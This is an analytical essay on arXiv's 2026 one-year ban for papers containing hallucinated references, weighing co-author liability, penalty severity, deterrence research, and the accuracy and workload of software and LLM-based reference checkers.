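The DFG's rule now has an exception, as *Guideline 14* says authors share responsibility for a publication "unless explicitly stated otherwise". The Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society in the discipline where Dietterich announced the ban, requires authors to be accountable for the whole work. But its *ACM Policy on Authorship* adds that, depending on the circumstances, "not all authors will necessarily be held equally accountable". A uniform ban is stricter than any of these standards.

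Banning every co-author might discourage people from signing papers to which they contributed little, because accepting credit would carry a risk. For *Coauthorship in physics*, Tarnow asked APS members to judge the co-authors of their own most recent paper. The probability that a third or later co-author did not deserve authorship was 23% under the APS guideline and 67% under the ICMJE's.

Kovanovic's appeal to trust among specialists also has a weakness, because the errors that trigger arXiv's ban take no expertise to find. A biologist who can't assess a colleague's statistical model has to trust it, but anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists.

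Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, objects that checking still takes time. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), he points out that economics papers pass back and forth between numerous co-authors, which can introduce errors, and complains that arXiv expects "every author to check every citation". In practice, a team can avoid a ban if one reliable person checks the final reference list. The other authors only need to make sure that someone has done it.

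Banning every co-author is easier to justify for leftover remarks and placeholder tables than for hallucinated references. Every co-author who read the final version should have seen the remarks and tables, but careful reading alone does not expose a hallucinated reference.

### The risk from colleagues

An author's exposure to colleagues' mistakes grows with the size of the team. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each author of a paper has a 0.5% chance of adding a hallucinated reference without checking it, independently of the others. In a team of *n* people, the chance that none of a careful author's *n* − 1 colleagues adds such a reference is 0.995^(*n*−1), so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^(*n*−1). The table shows this chance and how many of the banned authors would be bystanders if arXiv banned the whole team for one person's reference.

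| Number of authors | Risk from colleagues | Bystanders among those banned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 1 of 2 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 4 of 5 |
| 20 | 9.1% | 19 of 20 |
| 50 | 21.8% | 49 of 50 |
| 100 | 39.1% | 99 of 100 |

These are the risks that a paper contains a hallucinated reference. The risk of a ban is lower because arXiv misses many of these references. The calculation probably also exaggerates the risk for large teams because it assumes that authors make these mistakes independently. If they did, papers by larger teams would be affected more often, but Yin and colleagues found that hallucination rates fall sharply as teams grow. Larger teams have more people who might notice a mistake, and often only one or two members compile the bibliography. If one person handles all the references, the risk stays at 0.5% regardless of team size.

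However, the proportion of bystanders does not depend on independence. If one member of a team of 20 adds a hallucinated reference, banning the whole team also bans 19 people who did not add it. Some of them may have been negligent in approving the paper, but that is a different kind of negligence from adding the reference.

Large teams make it harder for members to supervise one another. *A quantitative perspective on ethics in large team science* (2014) measures a team's transparency as the number of members divided by the number of links between them. If every member works with every other, a team of five has 10 links and a team of 100 has 4,950, so the ratio falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. In practice, members of a large team deal with only a few colleagues and must rely on the team's procedures for the rest.

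Small teams can also create a large risk for someone who belongs to many of them. A supervisor who co-authors ten papers a year, each with four other people, relies on 40 contributions from colleagues. If each contribution has the same 0.5% chance of including a hallucinated reference, the chance that at least one of the year's papers will contain a colleague's hallucinated reference is 18%.

### arXiv's answer

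Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, addressed the problem in a CERN Courier interview published on 23 July 2026, two months after Kovanovic's commentary. He said arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, but only if everyone listed consented to it. If a team of thousands submitted an offending paper, arXiv would not suspend them all. It would trust the collaboration to identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main sanction. arXiv would flag that person for close inspection and might also suspend them.

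This largely answers Kovanovic's most extreme example and concedes his point that a uniform ban makes no sense for a huge collaboration. It does not quite match his scenario, though, because Sigurðsson described a member who bypasses the collaboration's internal process, whereas Kovanovic imagined a specialist whose hallucinated reference is in a paper that everyone else has approved in good faith. In that case, the paper was cleared for posting because the collaboration's own checks failed.

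Sigurðsson also did not say how many authors a team needs to qualify for this treatment. An exception for papers with thousands of authors does nothing for teams of five to fifty, which are far more common and usually have no committee to investigate their members. The blogger luispedro, who has worked in both computer science and the life sciences, describes such teams in *A few thoughts on #arXivgate* (2026). Some life sciences papers take more than ten person-years and have 20 to 30 authors, several of whom were never active at the same time. Some of these authors could not judge the whole paper even in principle, because the purpose of the collaboration is to combine their expertise. Kovanovic wrote of "dozens or hundreds" of authors, and Sigurðsson's statement does not assure teams with dozens of authors that the exception would cover them.

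Under the usual rule, a professor who leads a laboratory with many students would be liable for every paper they co-author, and they appear on far more papers than any of their students. This is partly fair, because under the APS guidelines senior researchers who lead junior colleagues are responsible for the entire paper. It is harder to defend holding a student liable if they contributed one measurement and had no power over the final text.

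A further difficulty is that people can be listed as co-authors without their consent. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Dietterich what would happen if a stranger put his name on an AI-generated paper without his knowledge. The Decoder reported that other researchers shared this worry. Sigurðsson said that unaffiliated authors had listed entire collaborations on papers without telling them. He called this major academic misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the relevant institution. In principle, then, arXiv should not ban someone whose name a stranger has misused.

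It is less clear how arXiv would establish who consented. Its help page *Authority Records* makes the submitter responsible for getting co-authors' consent. The submitter receives a password that co-authors can use to link the paper to their own accounts, but arXiv only recommends this. It also refuses to settle authorship disputes and sends complainants to the submitting author's institution. A person wrongly listed on a paper can report the falsified authorship to arXiv, and moderators consider appeals against bans, as *Nature* reported in *Researchers who use hallucinated references to face arXiv ban* (2026). But if one author says a colleague agreed to be listed and the colleague denies it, arXiv has to decide whom to ban even though it refuses to settle such disputes. An author who did consent would also have a motive to deny it once the paper could lead to a ban.

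### What happens to innocent co-authors

Studies of retractions give some idea of how much a colleague's offence can harm an innocent researcher. Mongeon and Larivière (2014), in *Costly Collaborations*, followed the co-authors of 293 biomedical papers that journals had retracted for fraud or error. They left out anyone they could identify as responsible and compared the others with researchers who had published unretracted papers in the same journal issues. In the five years after the retraction, 27.6% of the co-authors in fraud cases published nothing, compared with 20.3% in error cases and 12.1% in the comparison group. First authors in fraud cases had the highest rate, at 39.1%.

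An unchecked reference is closer to error than to fraud, but the results for errors are less reliable evidence about innocent people. Mongeon and Larivière could identify who was responsible in only 5 of the 114 papers retracted for error, so their sample must include many of the people who made the mistakes. They also count 358 of the comparison group's 1,862 members as having stopped publishing, which would be 19.2%, but other figures in the study fit the lower percentage better.

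Two other studies found little or no harm to co-authors. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) reports that the authors mainly responsible for a retraction lost citations, but their co-authors did not. In *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network* (2023), Sharma and Mukherjee examined 5,972 retracted papers with 24,209 authors and concluded that stigma rarely affected whom researchers worked with. These results may be compatible with Mongeon and Larivière's, because a researcher who has stopped publishing has no new papers to cite and no new co-authors to count.

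The evidence is mixed, and a retraction differs from a ban because it harms innocent co-authors only if colleagues and employers think less of them. A joint ban would harm them even if everyone who knew the circumstances thought they were blameless.

### Other ways of assigning blame

arXiv could ban only the submitter, whose account it can identify with certainty. This would spare most bystanders, but the person who uploads a paper may not have written the faulty part, and teams could give the job to whoever had least to lose. It would also help the customers of paper mills. Dietterich told *Nature* that some of the AI-generated content comes from these companies, which sell places on author lists. Someone who buys such a place has consented to it and deserves no protection as an innocent colleague, but a ban on the submitter alone would leave the buyer untouched.

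It would be fairer to ban only the author who added the reference. luispedro comes close to this view in arguing that "responsibility needs to flow to those who have the power to change things". But that author is hard to identify, because arXiv can tell from the paper that nobody checked the reference but not who added it, and the people who know may have reasons to protect a senior colleague. Such inquiries often fail in the retraction data, where investigators usually name a culprit for fraud and almost never for an error. Sholto David, who investigates research misconduct, told Grove that institutions should remain mainly responsible for investigating and sanctioning individuals. Universities have access to records that arXiv lacks, but Grove reports that some research funders appear to be losing patience with how slowly universities investigate.

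Teams could make the culprit easier to find by stating in each paper who did what. The APS now expects authors to be able to identify and attest to their specific contributions. In 2003, the National Academy of Sciences already recommended putting such statements in footnotes, but Brinkman was sceptical because "nobody ever does that". A statement that one author prepared the bibliography would at least give arXiv a starting point, although a team could also use it to blame a student in advance.

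A compromise based on the APS guidelines would hold the lead and supervising authors responsible for the whole paper, and the others only for their own parts or for faults that any reader would have noticed. This would still ban some people who had not added the reference, but they would have had the most control over the text and would usually get the most credit for it. arXiv would need submitters to declare who the lead authors were, since the order of names means different things in different fields.

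Whichever authors it punishes, arXiv could ask every co-author to confirm their participation before a paper appears, as one researcher suggested in reply to Dietterich's thread. This would prevent most misuse of strangers' names and give arXiv a record to check when someone denied consenting. It would be a nuisance for a team of fifty and impractical for one of thousands, which could confirm through a representative instead. Confirmation would also make joint responsibility fairer in small teams, because everyone would have had a clear chance to read the paper or decline to sign it. arXiv would still not know who had added a hallucinated reference, so for teams of specialists confirmation would work best together with the APS distinction between lead authors and limited contributors.

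## Whether a year's ban is too severe

Kovanovic calls the ban "drastic", and his reasons would apply even if arXiv punished only the person who added a hallucinated reference. In the text ScienceAlert republished, he calls such AI-related infractions "relatively minor" and says other problematic work receives no equivalent penalty.

### From one hallucinated reference to the whole paper

A single hallucinated reference usually does little harm. A reader loses a few minutes looking for a work that doesn't exist, and the author can remove the reference in the next version. arXiv treats it as serious because it suggests that the rest of the paper may not have been checked either. If authors don't check simple things, Dietterich asked in an interview with Nature, "what else are they not checking for?"

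The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had taken a milder view a few months earlier. After an independent analysis found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers from the 2025 conference, the NeurIPS board responded that the content of such papers was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Jessica (2026) rejected this defence, arguing that a hallucinated reference is as bad as a hallucinated experimental result because authors cite earlier work to support their claims. In Jessica's view, authors who let one through either don't understand the errors LLMs make or don't prioritise accuracy, and machine-learning researchers can hardly claim not to understand those errors.

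The comparison with experimental results is too strong for many references. One reader of the post pointed out that health researchers are expected to cite a study of a disease's burden just to explain why the disease is bad. If that study did not exist, the paper's own findings would still stand, which they would not if its measurements were invented. Jessica's point about priorities is harder to dismiss.

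However, the same post includes a story that weakens Dietterich's inference. A friend of Jessica's, rushing to meet a deadline, gave an LLM a complete and correct list of references and asked it to fix minor formatting problems. The model added a paper that does not exist and listed the friend as one of its authors, alongside renowned researchers. The friend didn't check the last step, but the mistake isn't evidence that the research was careless. An author who asks an LLM to write a literature review, references included, and pastes in the result has left much more unchecked.

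Both authors would have a hallucinated reference in their bibliography, and both could be banned under the wording of Dietterich's thread. A moderator could often tell the two apart by checking how the paper uses the reference. A formatting accident is plausible if the text never mentions the nonexistent work, but if the text describes its findings, someone has reported the results of a study that nobody carried out.

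The audit by Yin and colleagues provides some evidence that hallucinated references go together with other faults. In August 2025, references in papers that arXiv's moderators had rejected, presumably for other reasons in most cases, were 4.5 times as likely to be hallucinated as references in accepted papers. This supports Dietterich's inference as a generalisation.

But many papers with a hallucinated reference may still be acceptable, even if such references are more common in rejected papers. Suppose that arXiv receives 1,000 papers and rejects 100 of them, and that 9% of the rejected papers and 2% of the accepted ones contain a hallucinated reference. (These numbers are made up, but they preserve the ratio of 4.5.) Then 9 rejected papers and 18 accepted ones would contain a hallucinated reference. A paper with one would have a 1 in 3 chance of being among the rejected, compared with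 1 in 10 for the average submission, but the moderators would still have accepted two-thirds of the affected papers.

The real ratio of 4.5 to 1 also compares shares of references, not shares of papers. If some rejected papers had very many hallucinated references, the ratio between papers would be smaller. Moderators also reject papers for reasons such as a lack of originality, whereas Dietterich's claim is about unchecked errors in data, derivations and summaries, which Yin and colleagues did not test for. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a similar pattern at computational linguistics conferences, where peer review filtered out some of the papers with hallucinated references. They did not assess the quality of those papers either, and suggest that reviewers may have been reacting to other weaknesses.

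Yin and colleagues also compared the real references in papers that contained hallucinated ones with equally long reference lists from papers in the same month and subfield. The real references leaned more towards prolific and highly cited researchers, as hallucinated references do. The researchers call this suggestive evidence that an LLM chose many of them too, though a reference that an LLM recommends may still be apt. The finding is a reason to distrust the rest of the bibliography, but not the experiments.

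A hallucinated reference is therefore a good reason to examine a paper closely and to hold it back until the authors explain the mistake. It is weak evidence, though, that the results are wrong. "Relatively minor" fairly describes the formatting accident but not a table of placeholder data, which carries the same penalty and which Kovanovic does not mention.

### How arXiv treats other bad work

Kovanovic is right that arXiv has announced no fixed ban for discredited theories or weak reasoning, but he overlooks the other ways it can deal with such work. Its moderators can decline a paper that lacks originality, novelty or significance, or that needs a lot of revision. arXiv then scrutinises the author's later submissions more closely. It can also require some authors to establish a record in conventional journals and submit only work those journals have published.

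This last power closely resembles the second stage of the penalty that Dietterich announced, and it has no stated time limit. An author who keeps submitting papers on a discredited theory could lose the use of arXiv as a preprint server for longer than an author with one hallucinated reference. But arXiv uses this power case by case, after judging the work, while the AI penalty begins with a fixed-term ban for a first offence.

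arXiv also suspended people before May 2026, or at least had the power to do so under its Code of Conduct. Dietterich told Nature that it had already been issuing penalties for various breaches of the code, but that until recently it had no standard sanction for inappropriate use of generative AI.

The ban is harder to defend when compared with arXiv's treatment of plagiarism and falsified data than with Kovanovic's examples. Moderators can decline or withdraw a paper that contains either, and the code allows arXiv to suspend the author, but arXiv has published no fixed term for the suspension. Under the published rules, a researcher who deliberately copied someone else's work could receive only a warning, while one who overlooked a hallucinated reference would be banned for a year. arXiv may well treat plagiarists more harshly in practice, but outsiders cannot tell.

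Unequal treatment does not show which penalty is wrong, though. Valeri Kremnev, co-founder of the Berlin AI company sci2sci, noticed much the same inequality but drew the opposite conclusion. In a post that Nature quoted, Kremnev asked, "Why only AI hallucinations, folks?" and urged arXiv to fight slop in general.

There is a good argument for reserving fixed penalties for faults that arXiv can prove. Moderators have to use judgement to decide whether a theory is discredited or an argument illogical, and they read papers less closely than peer reviewers do. Some unpopular ideas also turn out to be right. Judgements of merit can also cause lasting resentment. One person replied to Dietterich's thread that, long before AI, arXiv had regularly rejected physics papers that reputable journals published. By contrast, two people who look up the same reference will usually agree on whether the work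 exists, and a wrongly accused author can settle the matter by producing it.

An author whose paper arXiv declines for lack of merit has a much harder task. According to the help page *Appealing a moderation decision*, the author must explain why the moderators should reconsider the work. Most appeals take up to two weeks. The author receives no detailed feedback and cannot appeal again, although the section chair may review whether the moderators followed procedure. A year's ban would be hard to defend if it depended on such a decision.

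Because the rule punishes only what is provable, the penalty does not match the harm an error does. Citing a real paper for a claim it does not support, for example, brings no ban, however badly it misleads readers. The rule might even encourage authors to confirm that each reference exists and then stop checking.

arXiv could also have chosen a penalty that affects one paper instead of a year's work. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, did this with researchers who broke its rule against using LLMs to write peer reviews. According to an email from the organisers that a reader quoted under Jessica's post, the conference lowered the offender's own submission by one level. A paper chosen for special attention became an ordinary one, and an ordinary one was out. Fifteen papers lost their place. The method had an unfairness of its own, since it spared the highest-rated papers from rejection,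 but it limited the loss to a single piece of work.

### How long the penalty lasts

The peer-review condition alarmed some researchers more than the one-year ban. Joy Buchanan, an economist who writes for the blog Economist Writing Every Day, pointed out on social media that the condition was "essentially a ban for life" from using arXiv for preprints. Buchanan reports that people seemed happy with the one-year ban until they understood this, and that they worried about letting one error slip through and never being able to post a working paper again.

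The announcement set no time limit on the condition, so it could be read as permanent. Ars Technica (2026) called it "a permanent requirement". The physicist behind the blog 4gravitons (2026), who supported the rule, read the condition as "probation" for an author's next few papers.

Sigurðsson described a gentler system to CERN Courier in July. After the year, the author can request reinstatement. arXiv will ask the author for peer-reviewed work only "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and after three such submissions it typically imposes no further restriction.

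This makes the lifetime objection much weaker. Kovanovic wrote two months earlier and could judge only the terms arXiv had announced. But Sigurðsson's terms come from an interview, "typically" is not a guarantee, and authors have to ask to be reinstated.

The condition also affects authors unequally. Someone who publishes one paper a year would need about three years to produce three peer-reviewed papers, making the penalty about four years long. Someone who publishes six a year could meet the condition in about six months. If papers that journals accept during the ban count towards the three, which Sigurðsson did not specify, a prolific author might meet it within weeks of the ban ending. The penalty therefore lasts longest for people who publish slowly, such as students, even though they are not the ones flooding arXiv with papers.

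### Whether the ban will deter careless authors

Specialists in research integrity welcomed the ban but disagreed about whether it would work. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who studies paper mills, told Times Higher Education that "we have a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms". She saw the ban as aimed mainly at paper mills, not legitimate authors, and noted that authors could appeal. Dietterich made no such distinction in his thread, however, and a ban may not work well against paper mills, because a mill can sell places on its next paper to new customers and easily check the paper's references before delivery.

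Reese Richardson commended arXiv for trying to discourage worthless AI-generated work, but doubted that it could enforce the rule. Authors will post thousands of papers with hallucinated references every year. arXiv would have to judge each case and answer appeals, which Richardson expected to be onerous even for a small fraction of these papers. If arXiv enforced the rule selectively to save effort, the risk of punishment could become too low to change anyone's behaviour.

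The expected penalty for an offence is the chance of a ban multiplied by its length. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that authors post 10,000 papers with hallucinated references in a year and arXiv acts on 100 of them. The chance of a ban is then 1%, and the expected penalty is 0.01 × 365, or about 3.7 days without access to arXiv. The table gives the expected penalty in days for other combinations.

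| Chance of a ban | One-month ban | One-year ban | Three-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 18 | 55 |
| 20% | 6 | 73 | 219 |

A one-month ban that reaches one offender in five carries a higher expected penalty than a one-year ban that reaches one in a hundred. This calculation assumes that doubling certainty has the same effect as doubling severity, but research on crime suggests that certainty matters more. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin writes that the conventional wisdom, "backed by considerable research evidence", is that certainty of punishment deters people more than severity does. More specifically, Nagin argues, the certainty of being caught matters most. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises Nagin's earlier work for American policymakers, concludes that even draconian punishment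 deters poorly when offenders see only a slim chance of being caught. The consequence must still be unpleasant, but it "need not be draconian", Nagin writes in a passage quoted by the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence is based on certainty of apprehension not severity of punishment*.

These findings support Kovanovic's view that arXiv could manage with a milder penalty, but they concern crime, which is an imperfect comparison. The National Institute of Justice describes deterrence as a theory of choice, in which people weigh benefits against drawbacks. An author who believes that a reference is real has not chosen to cite a nonexistent work, so a threat can influence only whether the author checks the bibliography. Checking takes little effort, and even a small risk of a one-year ban might persuade a sensible author to spend an hour on it.

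That depends on whether the author thinks the risk is real. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tom Tyler (2024) stresses that people respond to the risk they perceive, and reports that researchers consider deterrence a costly way to achieve small gains in compliance. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv was publicising the sanctions to deter people, and the first post of the thread soon had more than 620,000 views. To keep the threat credible after the news faded, arXiv would need to show that it was imposing the bans.

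arXiv does not appear to have published any count of bans or appeals. In October, the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a *Nature* report, wrote that arXiv had banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references, but it did not say how many. Without such figures, authors cannot estimate their risk, and outsiders cannot tell whether arXiv is enforcing the rule selectively, as Richardson feared.

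The risk is unknown and probably varies between researchers. When someone replying to the thread predicted that arXiv would go easy on well-known people and institutions, Dietterich conceded that its process and moderators could be biased, and invited researchers to study this. arXiv picks out papers for scrutiny with a standard LLM detector, which looks for prose that seems AI-generated, not for hallucinated references. A researcher who has an LLM polish the English and checks every reference may therefore attract more attention than one who writes the text unaided but takes the bibliography from a chatbot without checking it, even though only the second has done anything to deserve a ban.

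Submissions have not fallen since the announcement. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submission counts are a poor test of deterrence, because authors who had started checking their references would submit just as many papers. The audit by Yin and colleagues uses data that end in August 2025, so repeating it with papers from after May 2026 would be a better test.

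Even if the ban deters no one, it could help by keeping repeat offenders out. In a comment quoted by Buchanan, Sigurðsson said that some of the work arXiv rejects is "really really egregious", and that the extra consequences are largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying repeatedly. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature of informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the AI slop. Dietterich said something similar in October, in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) in 404 Media: a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. If so, a few hundred bans could save the moderators a lot of work.

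Hallucinated references, by contrast, are spread so thinly that Yin and colleagues explicitly rejected the idea that a few offenders were responsible. Banning the heaviest submitters would therefore help moderators more than it would improve the accuracy of bibliographies. It might improve accuracy somewhat more now than it would have a few years ago, because the output of arXiv authors who cite hallucinated works, relative to comparable colleagues, has nearly doubled from its level before 2023.

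Natalie Khalil objects that the ban treats a symptom. Khalil founded Reviewer 3, which sells AI assistance with peer review, so she has a commercial interest in other solutions. She told Nature that banned researchers "will still do research, just elsewhere", and argued in October that papers rejected by arXiv become somebody else's problem. Dietterich agreed that platforms need to work together, but answered that arXiv need not accept irresponsible work just because its authors can post it elsewhere. His reply is sufficient for arXiv, since Khalil's argument would count against rejecting any bad paper, but it does not help readers of other platforms such as SSRN, which already had a hallucination rate about five times arXiv's in August 2025.

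If certainty of punishment matters more than severity, arXiv would gain more from catching a larger share of offenders than from keeping the ban at a year. A milder penalty would also need less procedure, because a mistaken decision would do less damage. Returning the paper without further penalty would be too mild, since careless authors could leave the moderators to find their errors, correct only those and submit again. A suspension of a month or two would avoid that. But arXiv cannot catch many more offenders through manual checks. Its nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day, according to 澎湃新闻, and the arXiv papers in the audit by Yin and colleagues had about 30 references each. Checking them all would mean looking up about 30,000 references a day.

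## Checking references by software

Instead of a harsh ban, Kovanovic proposes that AI systems check whether every reference is a real paper and that a person review whatever they flag. Such software already existed when he wrote. Tay names ten reference checkers, several of them free, and conferences have begun to use them in rejecting papers. The checkers cost little to run and catch many invented references. The human review is harder, because most of the flagged references turn out to be real, and a person has to confirm that.

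### How a checker works

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, describe their checker, CiteVerifier, in detail. They built it for their audit of conference papers, and it handles a reference in up to five steps:

1. A parser called GROBID splits the reference, as printed in the PDF, into authors, title, year and place of publication.
2. CiteVerifier looks for the title among its own earlier results, then in DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, and then in Google Scholar.
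3. If it finds no match, it searches the web, which may turn up technical reports and preprints too new for the databases.
4. If that fails too, an LLM parses the reference again, in case GROBID split it in the wrong place, and the search starts over.
5. If the closest title found is still not similar enough to the one in the reference, CiteVerifier flags the reference.

The LLM only repairs badly parsed references. An ordinary program compares titles to determine whether a work exists, so the LLM cannot confirm a paper it has made up.

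The comparison uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Turning "Sleep and memory" into "Sleep and memories" takes three edits, changing the *y* to an *i* and adding an *e* and an *s*. *HalluCitation Matters*, which uses the same method, calculates the similarity of titles *a* and *b* as 1 − *d* / max(|*a*|, |*b*|), where *d* is the edit distance and |*a*| and |*b*| are the titles' lengths in characters. The longer title here has 18 characters, so the score is 1 − 3/18, or 0.83.

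Both studies set the threshold at 0.9, so the same small error can pass in a long title but be flagged in a short one. A checker would flag "Sleep and memories" if the real title were "Sleep and memory", a difference of three edits. Three edits in a title of 100 characters would leave a score of 0.97, and the reference would pass.

Xu and colleagues chose 0.9 after comparing two groups of references. Only 0.4% of references to real papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of references that LLMs had generated. The 0.4% is the title comparison's false-alarm rate. The 50.3% is not a detection rate, because many of the LLM-generated references were to real papers that the models had remembered correctly, and a perfect checker would have passed those. These references came from a test in which 13 models had to supply references for 40 areas of computer science. The researchers also examined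 400 references that CiteVerifier had passed and 400 that it had rejected. All 400 of the passed references were valid, and 392 of the rejected ones were invalid.

CiteVerifier can still miss an invented reference if its title closely resembles a real one. It also doesn't check authors, so a reference with a real title and the wrong names will pass.

### What the flags turned out to be

Xu and colleagues ran CiteVerifier on 2.2 million references and had 2,530 flagged references left after filtering out text-extraction errors. Sixteen research assistants checked each of these at least twice over about a month. They found that 1,301 were real papers and 490 were websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739, or 29%, were invalid. Of these, 136 were real works with seriously wrong details, and 603 were untraceable.

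The researchers also checked 400 of the references that the software had passed in the audit, and found no invalid ones. This is weak evidence that the software missed few. If 1 in 500 of the passed references were invalid, a sample of 400 would still contain no invalid ones about 45% of the time, but the audit would have missed some 4,400, six times as many as it found.

Another audit suggests that CiteVerifier may have missed many invalid references. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used RefChecker, which consults several databases and then searches the web for any reference still unresolved. They report that roughly 1 in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that were probably hallucinated. Xu and colleagues, whose audit included both conferences, found at least one invalid reference in only 1.61% of papers from 2025.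 Part of the difference is probably due to RefChecker also counting references with substantially wrong author lists. The rest could be due to misses by CiteVerifier or false alarms by RefChecker.

False alarms usually have ordinary causes. In Tay's informal test of 100 references from AI search tools, a checker called Scholar Sidekick flagged seven, all of which were real works. Some had different titles in different versions. Others lacked a DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, or had the wrong first author. One title was missing a word, with "Unseen" in place of "Cite Unseen". *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, likewise found that most suspicious references were mismatched records, valid variants or ordinary mistakes, but it also confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers.

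Extracting text from PDFs causes many more false alarms. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17% of 5,514 references in 50 AI survey papers on arXiv were "phantoms". But by İlter's classification, 78.5% of these were references to real papers, garbled by the extraction software, and only 48 references resembled nothing in the databases. A later version of the study has a more cautious title, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. arXiv could avoid some of these false alarms because many authors submit the LaTeX source files of their papers. Yin and colleagues could extract references from such files for 60.9% of submissions.

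### Whether an LLM can do the checking

Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is much less reliable than looking the work up. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 the same 100 references, half valid and half invalid. On average, the models judged 38% correctly, less than the 50% expected from guessing, and rejected 70% of the valid ones. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, scored 56% by calling almost everything invalid. The researchers had switched on web search through an outside service, but they warn that this setting may not have activated the models' own search tools, so the result is a poor guide to how well a model does when it searches.

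*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested newer models between May and September 2026. Its benchmark has 2,526 references, some correct and some with one of 14 kinds of fault, from invented papers to swapped author lists. Most of the faulty ones are real references that the researchers altered. The table gives results for part of the benchmark. The last two columns, calculated from those results, show what share of flags would be correct if 2% or 0.4% of all references were hallucinated. Kim and colleagues consider 2% realistic for a conference, and 0.4% is close to the estimate by Yin and colleagues for arXiv in August 2025.

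| Checker | Hallucinated references caught | Real references flagged | Correct flags at 2% | Correct flags at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no lookup | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no lookup | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no lookup | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Lookup program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% | 9.7% |

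Bayes' rule gives the share of a checker's flags that are correct as *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of references that are hallucinated, *c* is the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* is the share of real references that it wrongly flags. When *p* is small, even a low *f* can produce more false alarms than hits, because there are far more real references than hallucinated ones. If 2% of 1,000 references were hallucinated, Claude Opus 4.7 would catch about 18 of the 20 hallucinated ones but would also flag about 151 of the 980 real ones.

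GPT-5.1 caught more hallucinated references when it could look them up in databases, but it still flagged nearly half of the real ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though every database has gaps. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a study of legal citations, found that when real cases were missing from one court database, the AI agent that wrongly flagged the fewest looked for evidence of them elsewhere.

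In the best system in the table, a lookup program first sorts references into verified, hallucinated and uncertain, and the LLM investigates only the uncertain ones. Kim and colleagues wrote the lookup program while designing the benchmark, so they treat its score as an upper limit. Still, this arrangement, like CiteVerifier's, suggests that Kovanovic's "AI systems" should consist mostly of ordinary database searches, with an LLM handling the uncertain cases.

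All of these rates describe the models as they were when tested. Those models have since been superseded, and Kim and colleagues found that even the same model's rates could shift within months as its provider changed the service. Newer models may be better at judging recent papers, on which several of the older ones did especially badly. GPT-5.1 without lookups wrongly flagged 41% of real references in the main test, but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too recent for its training data. This weakness matters especially for arXiv because preprints cite a lot of recent work.

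In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free checkers under more ordinary conditions, on three documents with 71 sound references and 33 problematic ones. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 problematic references. The sample is tiny and deliberately difficult, and "problematic" includes incorrect details as well as invented works. Still, the results show that CiteVerifier's low false-alarm rate on well-indexed conference papers may not carry over to other tools and papers.

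### The workload at arXiv

The computing cost is negligible. Russinovich and colleagues ran RefChecker for about $0.04 per paper in one large scan. At that price, checking all 42,152 papers that arXiv received in October 2026 would have cost about $1,700.

Human time is the scarcer resource. CiteVerifier raised 1,791 false alarms in 2.2 million references, counting the non-academic sources, which is 0.08% per reference. At that rate, a paper with 40 references has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0008)^40, or about 3%, of at least one false alarm. That would affect about 1,350 of October's submissions. The table shows how quickly this number grows with the false-alarm rate.

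| False alarms per real reference | Source of the rate | Papers with a false alarm | Papers in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | CiteVerifier, full audit | 3.2% | 1,350 |
| 0.4% | CiteVerifier, title comparison only | 15% | 6,240 |
| 3.7% | Best system in *HALLMARK* | 78% | 32,800 |

These figures are illustrative and rest on three assumptions. The first is that papers have 40 references, the average in the audit by Xu and colleagues. With 30, which is closer to the arXiv papers that Yin and colleagues examined, the figure in the first row falls to about 1,000 papers. The second is that false alarms are independent. A parser that misreads one reference will probably misread others in the same bibliography, which would concentrate the alarms in fewer papers. The third is that rates from computer science apply to all of arXiv. Checkers may do worse in fields whose literature is older,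 less completely indexed or not in English.

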